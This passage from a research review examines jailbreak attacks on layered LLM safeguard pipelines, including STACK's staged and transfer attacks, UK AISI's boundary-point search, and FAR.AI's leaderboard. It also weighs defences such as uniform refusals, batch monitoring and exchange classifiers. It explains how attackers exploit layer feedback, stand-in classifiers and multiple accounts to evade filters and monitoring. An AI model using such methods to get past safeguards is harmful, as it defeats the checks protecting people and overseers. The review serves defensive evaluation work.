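The output classifier in STACK scored only complete answers, unlike Anthropic's streaming classifier. McKenzie and colleagues write that streaming would make their transfer attack ineffective, because the jailbreak they transferred depends on the classifier receiving the whole answer before deciding. They tried to transfer a kind of jailbreak that did not depend on this, but could not do so effectively. They do not say that streaming would stop the layer-feedback attack, and they tested neither attack against it. Streaming also has a drawback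 for the defender, since users may read the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier cuts it off.

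## The recommendations and the evidence since

McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to hide which layer blocked a request, to keep their classifiers distinct from public models and moderation services, and to test their pipelines with attacks designed for layered defences. They derived the first two measures from how their attacks work, but did not repeat the attacks on a pipeline with those measures in place. The evidence for and against them therefore comes from later research, mostly on commercial systems.

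### Hiding which layer blocked a request

The 71% attack relied on feedback about which layer had blocked a request. Claude Opus 4's API gave this feedback directly, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5 from the system's behaviour over several requests. Without it, the search in the earlier three-layer example would take about a billion tries instead of 3,000.

McKenzie and colleagues propose that companies make all refusals look alike, for example by having the target model write a refusal whenever a classifier blocks something. They also propose running every request through all the layers, even after an early layer has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked the request.

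Running every layer wastes some computation, because the target model answers even the requests that the input classifier blocks. The amount depends on how often that classifier blocks. In the STACK pipeline, the two classifiers together refused 15% of harmless requests and blocked roughly equal shares, so the input classifier must have blocked at least 7.5% of them, or about one in 13. Anthropic's newest system in Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of traffic, so it would write at most one unneeded answer per 2,000 requests, too few for the extra computation to be much of an objection.

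The cost is higher where a company saves money by skipping a layer. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier that costs three times as much per request. If the cheap classifier's cost is 1, running both on everything would multiply the cost of screening by

$$\frac{1 + 3}{1 + 0.1 \times 3} \approx 3.1$$

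The first classifier in a cascade never blocks anything itself, so its decisions would be visible only as a longer wait, if at all. A fixed delay could hide this but would slow responses for users.

If an answer streams word by word and stops halfway, the user can tell that the output classifier stopped it. To hide this, a company would have to hold back every answer until the classifier had checked all of it. That would also make everyone wait longer, including the great majority whose requests are harmless.

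Vague refusals also hurt honest users. A chemist whose harmless question goes unanswered can't tell whether to reword it or report a classifier's mistake. Anthropic partly avoided this problem with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by having an older model answer when the safeguards trigger. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the requests are harmless. The substitute answer is more useful than a refusal, but it hides the fact that the safeguards triggered only if users can't tell the two models apart.

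### Monitoring across many requests

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack can find universal jailbreaks for the strongest commercial classifiers when the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged each request. Hiding which layer refused a request is therefore not enough, because users can still see whether they got an answer even if all refusals look the same. Uniform refusals would make the attacker's information less reliable, since a refusal might come from the target model rather than the classifier, but how much this would slow such an attack is an open question.

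The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's input classifier. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop it, and recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose a classifier mistakenly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests. A user who sends 1,000 requests would then get half a flag on average. If the flags are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in six billion, so an account with ten flags deserves attention even if all ten requests were blocked and did no harm. A classifier that scores each request separately cannot detect this pattern.

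In practice, flags are not independent. A toxicologist may trigger the same classifier every working day, so repeated flags are a better reason to review an account than to close it automatically. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, which the company would have to link. The company has to keep and analyse records of what its users ask, which some customers will not accept.

Neither research group faced this obstacle in its experiments. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. McKenzie and colleagues write that they would have lost their account over their tests on Claude if Anthropic had not approved the work. The low prices therefore leave out what may be the attacker's largest expense. They also leave out the skill required. UK AISI's method took months to develop, and a researcher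 at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help.

Monitoring is best at catching the search for a jailbreak. Using a universal jailbreak once it has been found takes few requests, and a person who got it from someone else may never have produced a suspicious pattern. The transfer attack in STACK is also hard to detect this way, because most of its search takes place on the attacker's own computer.

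### Keeping classifiers distinct from public models

McKenzie and colleagues consider transfer attacks harder to prevent than staged ones. They advise companies not to release their safeguard classifiers, or closely related models, either for download or through moderation services. They also suggest training the classifiers on private data or starting from an unreleased model, so that they are unlike anything an attacker could practise on.

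This is plausible, but STACK did not measure it. The experiment used one stand-in and one target, so it can't show how quickly the attack's success rate falls as the two become less alike. Withholding closely related models would not have prevented the 33% result, because the stand-in and the target came from different companies. A September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to frontier systems. Transfer evidently happens outside the laboratory, but a jailbreak that overcomes a model's refusal training won't necessarily fool a separate classifier.

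Anthropic already follows much of the advice. It trains its classifiers on its own synthetic data and builds them from versions of Claude Haiku, a model that customers can query but not download. Its newest system adds linear probes, simple classifiers that read the target model's internal calculations while it writes. An outsider without the model's weights cannot build a close copy of such a probe. However, McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks got past monitors of this type.

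Keeping classifiers secret also has disadvantages. Small developers depend on public classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A company that offers one would have to maintain a separate private version for its own products. Outside researchers also can't examine a classifier that is kept private. A company can still publish the rules its classifiers follow. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

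Against UK AISI's attack, a private classifier has no special advantage. The attack needs no stand-in, because it works on the production system itself.

### Judging answers together with requests

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a redesign of Anthropic's pipeline that evaluates the answer together with the request. In the older Constitutional Classifiers, as in the STACK pipeline, the output classifier received only the answer. Anthropic's further testing showed that some harmful answers look innocent on their own. For example, "Keep it cool and let it stand overnight" could be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous, depending on the request.

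The redesign replaces both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in the context of the request, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes it.

Red-teamers found 2 serious weaknesses in the new design in 226,000 queries (about 0.9 per 100,000), compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one (about 1.9 per 100,000). A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

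The numbers are small, however. If the two designs were equally robust, the new one would have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time by chance. A later round of tests, on the cascade of exchange classifiers, found 5 weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate. Combining both rounds reduces that probability to about 8%, although Anthropic changed the prizes and the questions between them.

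The redesign's weaknesses were also less severe. Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the older system worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. No participant in the later round found a jailbreak that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

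The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. The cascade cut that cost by a factor of 5.4, and the newest system, which uses a probe as its first stage, cut it by more than 40. If the older pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the newest system adds about 0.9%:

$$23.7\% \times 1.5 \div 40 \approx 0.9\%$$

McKenzie and colleagues hid the request from their output classifier to shield it from jailbreaks that had fooled the input classifier, which keeps the two classifiers' errors more independent. Anthropic gave up some of that independence so that its exchange classifier could read the response in the context of the request. Anthropic's results suggest that this tradeoff was worthwhile against human red-teamers, but they don't show how well the exchange classifier would withstand a staged attack.

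A pipeline could combine probes with classifiers that read only text. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination but tested a simpler design. Adding probes may provide some of the missing independence between safeguards, since they appear to detect different signals than text-only classifiers do.

### Testing with attacks designed for layers

The case for purpose-built tests is the most direct of the three, because the STACK pipeline looked secure until the researchers attacked it in stages. The 2026 revision reports that component-by-component attacks also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and that Anthropic and OpenAI patched some of them after the researchers disclosed them. These attacks support the general idea of attacking layers separately, but they did not use the exact STACK procedure, and the 71% figure still applies only to the open pipeline.

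Testing helps only if the developer acts on the findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports that even its experience with developers has been uneven, although it tests models for several companies before release. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee a fix. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

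A developer under pressure can respond quickly to a jailbreak. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies only to one known technique. UK AISI warns that its own attack is a general search method, which a company cannot patch in the same way, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against it.

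### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four commercial models' safeguards. Timm and colleagues collected 67 components of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tested these on weapons and cyber requests from DeepHarm and a second set in which the harmful intent is more explicit. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons.

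| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for random search by someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. For the two models without a known universal jailbreak, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what such a search would probably cost. For Grok, 77% of the attacks the expert chose were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, adds that some of the successful building blocks were available from public forums and code repositories.

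Timm and colleagues believe that the two strongest models benefit from more than a year of work on layered defences. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but cannot prove it, because the four models also differ in their refusal training and in many other ways. They recommend several measures that overlap with Anthropic's redesign, including filters that check the whole conversation and monitors that track a model's internal signals.

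The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including UK AISI's attack and the search method used in STACK. Timm and colleagues excluded them because a separate search for each case would have cost too much, but they note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not show that these models resist attacks like STACK. Gleave also says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

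UK AISI's figures illustrate how much the exclusion could matter. Its adaptive attack cost $330 against an Anthropic system that human red-teamers had spent thousands of hours testing. That figure is only loosely comparable with the $14,000, because the models, safeguards and account restrictions all differed.

According to company figures reported by SC Media, a public bounty programme for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, only two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Both findings can be true, because a model may be jailbroken on many individual requests even if no single jailbreak works on most of them.

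### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. It had chosen a wide safety margin for cyber requests and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two levels of access, intended to reduce the burden on legitimate specialists. Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, is open to everyone, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

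Independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that uses attacks gathered in open competitions. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%.

These are rates per attempt, whereas STACK's rates are for up to 40 tries. At 2.9% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 40 independent attempts would be at most about 69%. Gray Swan also ran a contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

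*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index tests refusals with common adversarial techniques, but a pipeline can resist those and still fail against an attack designed for its layers, as the Gemma 2 pipeline did.
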